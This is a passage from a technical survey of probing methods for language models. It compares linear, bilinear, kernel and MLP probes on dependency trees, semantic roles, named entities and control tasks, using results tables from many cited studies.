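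Pimentel and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. Their parsing probe passes each word's vector through an MLP separately, then combines the results with a bilinear score. Without hidden layers, the probe is bilinear, and they report that such linear versions cannot match the MLPs. The MLP processes only one word at a time, so the improvement must come from recoding each vector before the comparison. Each word's vector therefore seems to contain some information for finding heads that a bilinear score cannot use directly. The evidence is not conclusive, because they trained the linear versions in a separate experiment with a penalty on the size of the weights.

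Pimentel and colleagues found that linear probes were almost as good as MLPs in all five of their languages when the probe was given two linked words and only had to classify the relation between them. The cancellation does no harm here because each label has its own weights for both words. The vector for "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" may also already indicate that the word is a subject, in which case the probe hardly needs to combine it with the vector for "pushed".

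Labels are harder to guess from the words alone than parts of speech are. Pimentel and colleagues' dictionary lookup, which got 72% to 87% of parts of speech right, does worse here. It guesses the most frequent label for a pair of words and falls back on single words when the pair is new:

| Language | Dependency labels right |
|---|---|
| Basque | 67% |
| English | 68% |
| Finnish | 63% |
| Marathi | 62% |
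| Turkish | 58% |

Simple probes mainly struggle to identify which word a given word is syntactically linked to. The small gap on labels does not merely reflect how well word identity alone predicts them.

In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) report a much larger difference between probes. They trained probes with up to five hidden layers to predict which words in a sentence are linked, using vectors from the 12-layer BERT. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random linked pair higher than a random unlinked pair, so guessing yields 0.5.

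| Relation | Linear | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional modifier | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Object of a preposition | 0.622 | 0.662 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Determiner | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 0.688 | 0.722 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Subject | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The results in the linear column seem to reflect the additive limit. A probe that only adds up each word's separate contribution can still beat guessing on this task, because some words have more links than others, but it cannot identify which words are linked. The weak result with one hidden layer is odd, since one layer is enough in principle and Hewitt and Liang's MLP-1 does well on a similar task. How that probe was built or trained may explain the result. The table is therefore better evidence that linear probes fail on pairs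 than of how much tree information BERT encodes nonlinearly.

Hou and Sachan also applied the probes to vectors that they had computed from the dependency trees themselves, so the vectors certainly encoded the trees. The linear probe scored 0.562, barely better than guessing, while the probe with two hidden layers scored 0.964. They conclude that such scores depend mainly on the complexity of the probe. The ranking of the five relations also changes with the probe's depth. Prepositional modifiers rank second with a linear probe and last with two hidden layers.

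### Measuring distance in the tree

Another family of probes avoids the cancellation by comparing distances. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether words that are close in the dependency tree are also close in some projection of the vectors. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Old dogs slept" it is 1 between neighbors and 2 between "old" and "slept". The probe learns a matrix B so that the squared distance ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² matches the tree distance as closely as possible over all pairs of words in each training sentence. For a new sentence, an algorithm finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the percentage of true links that appear in this tree, regardless of direction and label.

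Researchers call this probe linear because B is a linear map, but the score it assigns to a pair is not linear in the vectors:

‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² = ‖Bh_i‖² − 2(Bh_i)·(Bh_j) + ‖Bh_j‖²

The middle term is a bilinear score with the symmetric matrix BᵀB. The last is a squared term that depends only on the candidate, which the bilinear probe lacked in the word-position example. However, distance is the same in both directions, so the structural probe cannot tell a head from its dependent. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) solves this without a hidden layer. It adds a second linear map that predicts one of 37 relations, and uses both maps to recover directed, labeled trees.

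White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a nonlinear version would find more correct links. They did not want to add an MLP, because its many extra parameters would make the comparison unfair. Instead they used kernels. A kernel κ(x, y) is a function that plays the part of a dot product between transformed versions of x and y, without anyone having to compute the transformation. The squared distance becomes

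κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

where x and y stand for the two words' vectors. The kernel (Bx)·(By) gives back the linear probe, and the others have the same number of learned parameters. White and colleagues tried a polynomial kernel, which raises the dot product to a power, a sigmoid kernel, which passes it through an S-shaped function, and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖Bx − By‖² / 2σ²), where σ is a constant that sets the scale.

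The probes were trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives the percentage of correct links, and its last column compares the RBF kernel with the linear probe.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF | RBF gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 2.60 (6% of errors) |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 4.81 (11%) |
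| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 3.18 (8%) |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 3.24 (10%) |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 8.44 (16%) |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 2.80 (7%) |

The RBF kernel performs best in every language, and the gains are statistically significant. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggest that the RBF kernel works so well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which weights words by the exponential of a dot product.

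The conclusion does not follow from the RBF results. Since κ(x, x) is 1 for this kernel, the squared distance works out as

2 − 2 exp(−‖Bx − By‖² / 2σ²)

and this rises whenever the linear distance ‖Bx − By‖ rises. For a given matrix B, the two probes therefore put all the pairs in a sentence in the same order from nearest to farthest. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so both probes produce exactly the same tree. Any tree that the RBF probe finds, a linear structural probe with the same B would find too.

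The kernel changes the matrix that the probe learns. The squared RBF distance is always below 2, so it cannot match the tree distance of any pair two or more links apart. Its gradient also shrinks as words move apart, and White and colleagues suggest that the probe therefore concentrates on close pairs. This suits a score that counts only direct links. Their study also measures the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs, and the result is consistent with this explanation. On that measure, the RBF probe beats the linear one in Basque, Tamil and Turkish but does worse in English, Finnish and Korean. White and colleagues also combined the kernel with penalties on the learned matrix, and they do not report how much of the gain came from the penalties.

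The linear probe may be at a further disadvantage because their formula uses the plain distance, where Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance. Plain distances cannot reproduce even some small trees. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the others, so the verb would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances avoid this problem because the dependents can lie in perpendicular directions from the verb. The missing square may be only a notation error, but if the code also omits it, the linear scores understate what a linear map can do.

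The polynomial kernel is a better test because it can rank pairs in orders that the linear distance cannot. It scores 1.7 points higher in English and 5.9 higher in Tamil, but between 1.1 and 8.3 lower in the other four languages, which is weak evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) could not reproduce the kernel probe because its description left them unsure how to compute the distances. They designed a simpler probe, which applies a nonlinear function to each projected vector and then measures the distance. On the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, their RBF version finds 69.71% of the links in the English Web Treebank and the linear probe finds 66.65%, so the RBF version makes 9% fewer errors. On the 24-layer BERT, the scores are 60.77% and 60.10%, or only 2% fewer errors. Unlike White and colleagues' RBF kernel, this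 design can change the order of the distances, so the result is evidence about the effect of nonlinearity. But the gain is inconsistent, and Pal and Pawar report no spread over repeated runs. Their printed formula would reduce each word to a single number, so they presumably applied the function to each entry of the vector separately.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) compared a distance-based probe with an MLP on GPT-2, which reads from left to right. Both probes imitate a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step, the probe predicts whether the parser links the top two pieces, and in which direction, or moves on to the next word. One version bases this prediction on the structural probe's distances, and a link becomes unlikely beyond a threshold distance. The other passes the vectors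 of the top two words through an MLP.

The MLP parses more accurately, and Eisape and colleagues infer that GPT-2's syntax is "not necessarily geometry-based". They expected the MLP to do better because it makes weaker assumptions. The distance-based version makes each decision from one distance or a comparison of two estimated tree depths, whereas the MLP can use everything in the two vectors. Its advantage may therefore come from the additional information as much as from the hidden layer. A bilinear probe for the same decisions would have helped to separate these two explanations.

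### How far to trust linear structural probes

An average score over ordinary text doesn't show which links a structural probe gets right. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked for patterns in the errors. They trained two probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the 24-layer BERT: the structural probe and the polar probe, a variant that also predicts each link's direction and label. Both use only a linear map. They used both ordinary text and 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time.

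The probes rely heavily on how close words are in the sentence. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", don't change the grammatical relation, yet separating the two by three words lowers accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also falls for links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes do no better than distances between the unprojected vectors. The predictability of the words has little effect on accuracy.

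One intervening noun is often enough to cause probe errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe's parses are wrong more often than right, typically because it links the verb to the nearer noun as well as to its subject. This error is more common when both nouns agree with the verb in number. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", which most people struggle to follow, the probes do best on the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", whose words are adjacent even though the pair is deepest in the tree.

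The probes nevertheless recover links far more accurately overall than raw distances or word order do, so they extract real syntactic information. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the failures. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, which may teach the probe to prefer neighbors. The language model may encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or it may not represent the structure accurately. Only the curved-surface explanation predicts that a nonlinear probe would do much better, and the researchers did not train one. Comparing an MLP with a linear probe on these same sentences, especially on subjects and verbs that are far apart, would reveal more about the gap than another average over ordinary text.

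Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained the linear structural probe on 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then measured the distance between the inner subject and verb in questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

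The tree distance between "him" or "he" and the inner verb is 1 in all three questions. But at most layers of every model, the probe's distance is longer in the second question and shorter in the third than it is in the first. Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units of sentence structure in Chomsky's theory of grammar that dependency trees do not mark. Whether or not they are right, the projected distances reflect more than the tree the probe was trained on. A wrong link may therefore result from other grammatical information in the same projection, and does not necessarily mean that the tree is missing or encoded nonlinearly.

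Chen and Chin also cite Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of a structural probe did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

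## Gaps on semantic roles and named entities

In the published comparisons, MLP probes beat linear ones by 7 to 12 points on semantic roles, which, like dependencies, involve two words. On named entities, which involve a single phrase, the MLP usually gains less than a point or even loses a few. The gap on roles is hard to interpret because the linear probes in those comparisons had other disadvantages besides lacking a hidden layer.

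### How voice and position interact

In English, the agent usually comes before an active verb and after a passive one. Mary is the agent in both "Mary pushed John" and "John was pushed by Mary". Suppose an entry p of the argument's vector is 1 if the argument comes before its verb and −1 if it comes after, and an entry v of the verb's vector is 1 if the verb is active and −1 if it is passive.

| Sentence | Argument | p | v | p × v | Role |
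|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary pushed John | Mary | 1 | 1 | 1 | agent |
| Mary pushed John | John | −1 | 1 | −1 | patient |
| John was pushed by Mary | John | 1 | −1 | −1 | patient |
| John was pushed by Mary | Mary | −1 | −1 | 1 | agent |

Changing either the position or the voice reverses the role, and changing both restores it. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or. A linear probe that receives the two vectors joined end to end can only compute a score of the form

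ap + bv + c

and choose "agent" if the score is positive. The two agents in the table require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two patients require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A bilinear probe can compute p × v directly. An MLP needs two hidden units, since the task is only to detect whether two entries agree.

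As with dependency labels, a linear probe may still succeed if the language model has already encoded the role linearly in the argument's vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives evidence that models can store similar information this way. Its linear probes predict the subject, object and verb of a sentence from a single vector for the whole sentence, with 77 options each for the subject and object and five for the verb. They are almost perfectly accurate on three recent embedding models, except for the object on one of them, ModernBERT. The sentences are simple, and subject and object are grammatical positions rather than semantic roles, but the task still requires distinguishing which noun fills which position, and a weighted sum is enough for that.

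In English, a linear score can also use the word "by", which often marks the agent of a passive verb. Let b be 1 if the argument follows "by" and 0 otherwise. The score p + v + 4b − 1 is then 1 for both agents in the table and −1 for both patients. This score fails on sentences like "Mary sat by John", where John follows "by" but is not an agent. To handle these sentences too, passive voice must count toward "agent" after "by" but against it before the verb. A single weight on v cannot do both, so an interaction is again necessary.

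Encoding a role in the argument's vector is not always enough either, because one word can have roles for several verbs. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", John is both the one persuaded and the one who leaves, so his correct label depends on which verb the example pairs him with. In a linear probe, the verb's vector can only shift each label's score, and the shift is the same for every argument.

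How often these cases matter in ordinary text is an empirical question. Most clauses are active, so a probe that relies mainly on position will often be right, and its failures on the rest may barely lower its average score.

### Roles on GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared logistic regression with an MLP on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They took five tasks from OntoNotes in the edge probing format. For tasks with two spans, both probes receive the span vectors joined end to end. The last two columns follow from their accuracies:

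| Task | Logistic regression | MLP | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.56 | 94.01 | 4.45 | 43% |
| Phrase type | 71.32 | 82.09 | 10.77 | 38% |
| Entity type | 87.81 | 88.43 | 0.62 | 5% |
| Semantic role | 77.43 | 84.13 | 6.70 | 30% |
| Coreference | 81.21 | 87.05 | 5.84 | 31% |

Classifying phrase type means, for example, telling a noun phrase from a verb phrase. In the coreference task, the probe predicts whether two expressions, such as "Disney" and "it", refer to the same thing.

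The two probes differ in their inputs as well as in the hidden layer. The logistic regression reads only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP reads a weighted average of all 12, with weights that it learns for each task. The part-of-speech result suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Hewitt and Liang found gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 points when both probes read the same layer of ELMo, whereas the gap here is 4.5 points. GPT-2's last layer is used to predict the next word and may represent the current word's part of speech less clearly than earlier layers do. If the choice of layers accounts for most of the part-of-speech gap, it could also account for much of the 6.7-point gap on semantic roles.

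The coreference scores need a different baseline because a classifier that always answers "no" is right on 78.33% of the test pairs. The logistic regression makes only 13% fewer errors than that classifier, while the MLP makes 40% fewer. Coreference depends on whether two expressions match, which a linear probe cannot represent because it adds up separate contributions from each expression. It can do little more than learn that pronouns, for example, are more likely than other expressions to refer back to something.

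### Roles and other pairs on BERT

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) gave both probes the same vectors, taken from the top layer of either the 12-layer BERT or RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Their MLP has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and both probes use the same light dropout. From most of the test sets, they removed every item that also occurs in the training data with only one label, since a probe could have memorized those labels. For OntoNotes coreference, they balanced the two labels instead.

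Besides roles, they tested several other tasks on pairs. Proto-role labeling replaces a single role with a list of properties, such as whether the participant was aware of the event or changed state. Relation classification names the connection between two nouns, for example a product and its producer. Definite pronoun resolution is a harder form of coreference. The scores are accuracies except for proto-roles, where they are F1:

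| Task | BERT, linear | BERT, MLP | Gap | RoBERTa, linear | RoBERTa, MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 67.79 | 80.26 | 12.47 | 68.71 | 80.86 | 12.15 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 70.68 | 81.97 | 11.29 | 67.21 | 83.70 | 16.49 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 75.12 | 77.91 | 2.79 | 76.61 | 77.31 | 0.70 |
| Relations | 55.10 | 65.04 | 9.94 | 50.88 | 63.80 | 12.92 |
| Coreference | 70.53 | 85.91 | 15.38 | 72.90 | 87.40 | 14.50 |
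| Definite pronouns | 48.37 | 59.94 | 11.57 | 50.15 | 51.63 | 1.48 |
| Dependency labels, web treebank | 69.35 | 80.57 | 11.22 | 71.78 | 81.63 | 9.85 |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 78.58 | 86.85 | 8.27 | 79.19 | 87.42 | 8.23 |

On semantic roles, the MLP makes 39% fewer errors than the linear probe with either model. The drops in accuracy that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply a gap of about 11 points for BERT on the full test set, so the choice of test items does not create the gap.

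The way they combined the two spans is a likelier cause. They averaged the vectors within each span and then averaged the two spans, so the probe receives one vector for the pair. If h₁ and h₂ are the span vectors, the linear probe's score for a label is

w·(h₁ + h₂)/2 = ½ w·h₁ + ½ w·h₂

with the same weights w for both. If the vectors were joined, the probe could weigh the verb and the argument differently. After averaging, it cannot tell which span contributed a feature. If one of the two is plural, for example, the average shows only that plurality is present. An MLP receives the same average, but its hidden units can respond to combinations of features that help to tell the two apart.

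Linear probes did almost as well as MLPs when Pimentel and colleagues had them predict the dependency relation between two linked words. In the table above, however, the MLP leads by 8 to 11 points on dependency labels and removes 35% to 40% of the linear probe's errors, about the same share as on roles. The contrast is only suggestive, because Pimentel and colleagues used other models and did not filter their test data in this way. But if averaging can produce a large gap on a task that otherwise has almost none, the 12-point gap on roles is weak evidence that roles in particular need an interaction.

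Relation labels have a direction, so "product and producer" is a different label from "producer and product". The correct label depends on which noun comes first in the sentence, and averaging loses that information unless the vectors themselves encode position.

Results on some of the smaller datasets are erratic. On definite pronouns, with fewer than 1,800 training examples, the MLP gains 11.6 points on BERT but only 1.5 on RoBERTa, while the linear probes do no better than guessing on either. The two proto-role datasets cover essentially the same task, yet the gaps are 11 and 16 points on one and 3 and 1 on the other. Both datasets involve pairs and both probes received averaged vectors, so neither a general need for interactions nor the averaging explains the difference.

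In the same study, the MLP leads by at most 1.4 points on part of speech, a task with only one span, so the large gaps do not come simply from how the researchers trained their linear probes. But it leads by more than 8 points on phrase type, which also has the largest gap in points on GPT-2. Phrase type involves only one span too, so the number of spans cannot fully explain the gaps. Phrases can be long, though, and the probe has to identify a phrase's type from a blend of many words. In both studies, the MLP's lead tends to be larger when the answer depends on how several words fit together than when one or two words nearly determine it.

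None of these comparisons on roles includes a bilinear probe, so the gaps above measure the MLP's lead over a linear probe, which adds up contributions. The gap on finding heads measured its lead over a bilinear probe, which multiplies features. A better test would give a linear, a bilinear and an MLP probe the same joined vectors from the same layer and score active and passive clauses separately. If the voice and position problem is real, the linear probe should lose most on passives, and the bilinear probe should recover most of that loss. If all three did equally well on passives, the language model must already have computed the roles.

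### Verb senses and the roles a verb takes

The best-controlled comparison related to roles is in Conia and Navigli (2022). *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models* trained linear and nonlinear probes on the vector of the verb alone, rather than on pairs, using English verbs from the CoNLL-2009 competition on role labeling. The probes predicted either the verb's sense, from a dictionary of numbered meanings, or its roleset, meaning the roles that appear with it in the sentence. In "He loved everything about her", the roleset is ARG0 for the one who loves and ARG1 for what he loves.

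Conia and Navigli measured accuracy on senses and F1 on rolesets, so a probe earns partial credit for getting some of the roles right. The nonlinear probe uses Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU. These are the results for the 12-layer BERT:

| Vector | Sense, linear | Sense, nonlinear | Roleset, linear | Roleset, nonlinear | Roleset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 84.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 3.1 |
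| Input embedding, without context | 84.7 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 1.2 |
| Top four layers joined | 92.8 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 89.2 | 3.9 |
| Weighted average of all layers | 94.4 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 3.7 |

A linear probe predicts a verb's sense as well as a nonlinear one, at least when the vector includes context. Probes reach about 85% accuracy even on a network with random weights, because most verbs in the data are used in their first sense. On rolesets, the nonlinear probe leads by 3.7 points with the weighted average, making 26% fewer errors than the linear one. The gaps are similar for RoBERTa, at 0.3 points on senses and 3.2 on rolesets.

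In Conia and Navigli's experiments, the nonlinear probe also leads by 3.1 points when BERT has random weights. They infer that the more expressive probe learns more of the task by itself, for example that most verbs take an ARG0 or an ARG1. They therefore warn against concluding that BERT stores rolesets nonlinearly.

The warning is reasonable, but part of the nonlinear probe's lead on the trained model probably comes from information about the sentence that a linear probe cannot use. The gain in points is about the same as with random weights, but the trained model left less room for improvement, so the gain removes 26% of the errors, against 11% with random weights. And if the nonlinear probe were only better at learning which roles each verb usually takes, it should gain as much with the input embedding, which identifies only the verb. It gains just 1.2 points there. How much of the lead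 comes from information about the sentence depends on whether one compares points or errors, and Conia and Navigli report no spread over repeated runs.

The voice and position problem doesn't affect this result, because the probe's input doesn't include the argument. If a hidden layer helps on rolesets, it does so by combining features within a single vector.

### Named entities

The direct comparisons on entities disagree about which probe is better, though most of the differences are small:

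| Vectors | Corpus | Name boundaries given | Linear | MLP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | CoNLL 2003 | no | 82.85 | 87.19 | 4.34 |
| GPT-2 | OntoNotes | yes | 87.81 | 88.43 | 0.62 |
| BERT | OntoNotes | yes | 87.95 | 84.55 | −3.40 |
| RoBERTa | OntoNotes | yes | 88.83 | 87.38 | −1.45 |
| BERT | CoNLL 2003 | no | 87.96 | 86.60 | −1.36 |
| RoBERTa | CoNLL 2003 | no | 88.65 | 89.44 | 0.79 |

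The ELMo row comes from Liu and colleagues, the GPT-2 row from Li and colleagues, and the BERT and RoBERTa rows from Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who removed memorizable items. The scores are not comparable between studies, but the gaps between linear and multilayer perceptron probes are informative.

When the example specifies where the name begins and ends, the MLP gains little or does worse. The GPT-2 result is more convincing than its confounded design suggests, because the MLP gained only 0.6 points even with all 12 layers to draw on in addition to its hidden layer. On BERT with OntoNotes, the MLP makes 28% more errors than the linear probe. With 1,024 hidden units, it could have reproduced the linear probe exactly, so the problem must be in its training. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained both kinds of probe for three passes over the data with the same learning rate, which may suit the linear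 probe better.

A small gap makes sense for this task because a name is usually short and each of its words tends to indicate the type of the whole name. In "Barack Obama", both words point to a person, so adding up their contributions works well.

To learn why their linear probes did poorly on named entities and some other tasks, Liu and colleagues trained two larger probes on ELMo. One was an MLP-1 with 1,024 hidden units, and the other was a small recurrent network followed by a linear layer, with almost the same number of parameters. The MLP takes only the word's own vector as input, while the recurrent network can also use information from other words in the sentence. They also trained a full-sized recurrent model with an MLP on top to estimate the best possible score.

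| Task | Linear | MLP | Full-sized model | Share of the distance the MLP covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 82.85 | 87.19 | 90.05 | 60% |
| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.34 | 95% |
| Enclosing phrase, three levels up | 67.50 | 78.80 | 90.38 | 49% |

The last column divides the MLP's gain by the gain of the full-sized model. For grammatical errors, the word's own vector already contains almost everything the full-sized model can use, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For the phrase three levels up in the parse tree, half of the gap to the full-sized model remains, and the small recurrent network does better than the MLP, at 84.96. The probe evidently needs information from neighboring words that the vector lacks. For entities, which fall in between, the MLP removes a quarter of the linear probe's errors, so the linear result understated what ELMo's vectors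 contain.

The probe on ELMo had to find the names as well as classify them, which may explain why a hidden layer helped. Finding where a name starts depends on both the word and its context, and these cues may not combine additively. But BERT and RoBERTa show no such gap on the same corpus. They may encode the boundaries more directly, or the difference may come from the scoring and the choice of test items. Liu and colleagues also report the best layer for each probe separately, so the linear probe and the MLP may have used different layers.

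Even when the gap is small, both probes can miss information that the language model can work out about an entity. Li and colleagues tested a method without a separate probe. They gave the frozen GPT-2 the sentence, a separator and the name as one text, and had it predict a label symbol as the next word. Training adjusted only a prefix of artificial tokens. This method reaches 93.81% on entities, 5.4 points above the MLP, and makes 47% fewer errors. It leads by only 1.3 points on roles and by 3.5 on coreference.

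GPT-2 reads text from left to right, which may explain much of the lead on entities. Its vector for "Jordan" is identical in "Jordan borders Syria" and "Jordan scored twice", so no probe of that vector can tell the country from the player. The prompt repeats the name after the sentence, where GPT-2 can use the whole sentence as context.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), Cao, Sanh and Rush also outperform an MLP without adding one. They switch off some of the language model's weights so that the remaining subnetwork does the task. This subnetwork probe is more accurate than an MLP-1 on parts of speech, dependencies and entities, at every level of complexity they allowed. But removing weights changes the vectors, so the result does not compare two probes on the same representation. Like the prompting result, it shows that a frozen model can support higher scores than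 an MLP reaches on the model's usual vectors.

### Studies that leave the gap open

Several well-known studies of semantic roles and named entities cannot show how much a hidden layer adds, either because they use only one kind of probe or because they change several things at once. Tenney and colleagues used only MLPs, so the 16-point gain from context on semantic roles comes from changing the vectors, not the probe. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) also uses one edge probing design throughout, and compares role labels from different linguistic theories.

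*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020) tested how well RoBERTa's vectors support a parser for semantic dependencies, which link words by meaning and resemble semantic roles. Wu and colleagues compared a lightweight probe on frozen vectors with a ceiling model, whose training also adjusts RoBERTa. This suits their question of how much of the task RoBERTa has already learned. But the difference in score combines the effects of simplifying the classifier and freezing the language model, so it cannot be used as a gap between linear and MLP probes.

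Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used only linear probes. They trained four small transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested them on roles in the form of questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?" and the answer is "the dog". The probe has two sets of weights, one to score each word as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. It is scored by F1, here the overlap in words between its answer and the correct one:

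| Transformer parameters | Random weights | Frozen | Fully trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The frozen models score 8 to 21 points lower than the fully trained ones, and the difference grows with model size. No MLP was tested on the same vectors, so it is unclear whether the frozen vectors lack the relevant information or encode it nonlinearly. Training also still adjusts the frozen models' input word embeddings, which Griffiths and Musolesi kept trainable so that the models could adapt to the separator between question and sentence. When they probed single layers without this adaptation, F1 was between 10 and 26, although those probes had only 500 training examples.

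The design also avoids the voice and position problem. The question comes before the sentence in the input, so the transformer can match the verb with its arguments before the linear probe is applied. The vector for "dog" may already reflect that the question is about the walker. A linear probe could therefore succeed here but still fail when given separate vectors for a verb and an argument.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, come closer to a direct comparison. They measured whether frozen vectors yield better edge probing scores after passing through an extra module. One module is a graph neural network, which exchanges information between words along the links of the dependency tree. Another is an MLP with two layers, which transforms each word's vector separately. The MLP helped more on average with all three language models.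 The scores are macro F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, and each pair of numbers is the score without and with the MLP:

| Task | BERT | T5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 26.18 → 29.17 | 24.35 → 28.20 | 22.23 → 23.91 |
| Entity type | 85.91 → 87.29 | 77.21 → 85.54 | 69.55 → 74.03 |
| Coreference | 89.09 → 90.84 | 86.66 → 89.51 | 80.16 → 82.82 |
| Relations | 67.94 → 75.56 | 65.50 → 73.35 | 61.70 → 62.76 |

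Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether the classifier that follows the module is linear, so the first number in each pair may not be the score of a linear probe. The coreference scores suggest that the classifier is not linear. A linear classifier would have to judge whether two expressions match by adding up separate contributions, and on GPT-2 that approach was only 2.9 points better than always answering "no". A macro F1 of 89 without the extra module would be surprising for a linear classifier. If the classifier already has a hidden layer, the table shows the gain from a deeper MLP.

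The scores would not test the interaction between verb and argument even if the classifier were linear. The added MLP transforms each word separately before the probe combines them, so a linear classifier would still just add a contribution from the verb to one from the argument, and could not compute the exclusive-or of voice and position.

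## Memorized word identity measured with control tasks

Part of an MLP's lead over a linear probe may come from memorizing words, as in the probe confounder problem. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorize words, and found that MLPs can memorize much more than linear probes. It is harder to establish how much MLPs gain from this ability on linguistic tasks. The best evidence comes from probes with restricted capacity.

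### Building a control task

A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that depend only on the word type. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and score it on new sentences.

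The result might look like this:

| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ended | the | determiner | adverb |
| The run ended | run | singular noun | preposition |
| The run ended | ended | past-tense verb | singular noun |
| Dogs run | dogs | plural noun | singular noun |
| Dogs run | run | present-tense verb | preposition |

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, but its control tag is the same in every sentence. Control tags are random, so a language model cannot have learned them from text. The probe has to use the labels to learn each word's control tag separately.

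A probe can memorize control tags only for words that occur in the training data, which limits its control accuracy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table reaches this ceiling without learned parameters by returning the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for a new one. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common tag is right for 13% of those, the ceiling is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%. If no test word occurs in training, the ceiling drops to chance and the control task serves no purpose, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues for its own probes of how language models count characters.

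Dependencies need a different scheme because the answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang draw one of three behaviors for each word type, with equal probability. Its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Suppose "Mary" draws "last" and "John" draws "first":

| Sentence | Word | Real head | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|
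| Mary pushed John | Mary | pushed | John |
| Mary pushed John | John | pushed | Mary |
| John thanked Mary yesterday | John | thanked | John |
| John thanked Mary yesterday | Mary | thanked | yesterday |

Control accuracy on dependencies reflects both memory for words and the ability to compare pairs. To attach "Mary" to the last word, a probe must determine from the candidates' vectors which one comes last. To attach a word to itself, it must detect that two vectors are the same. A purely additive probe would fail on this task for the same reason it fails on real heads.

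### How much each probe can memorize

These results are for ELMo's first layer with the default settings. Rounding makes some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two accuracies.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
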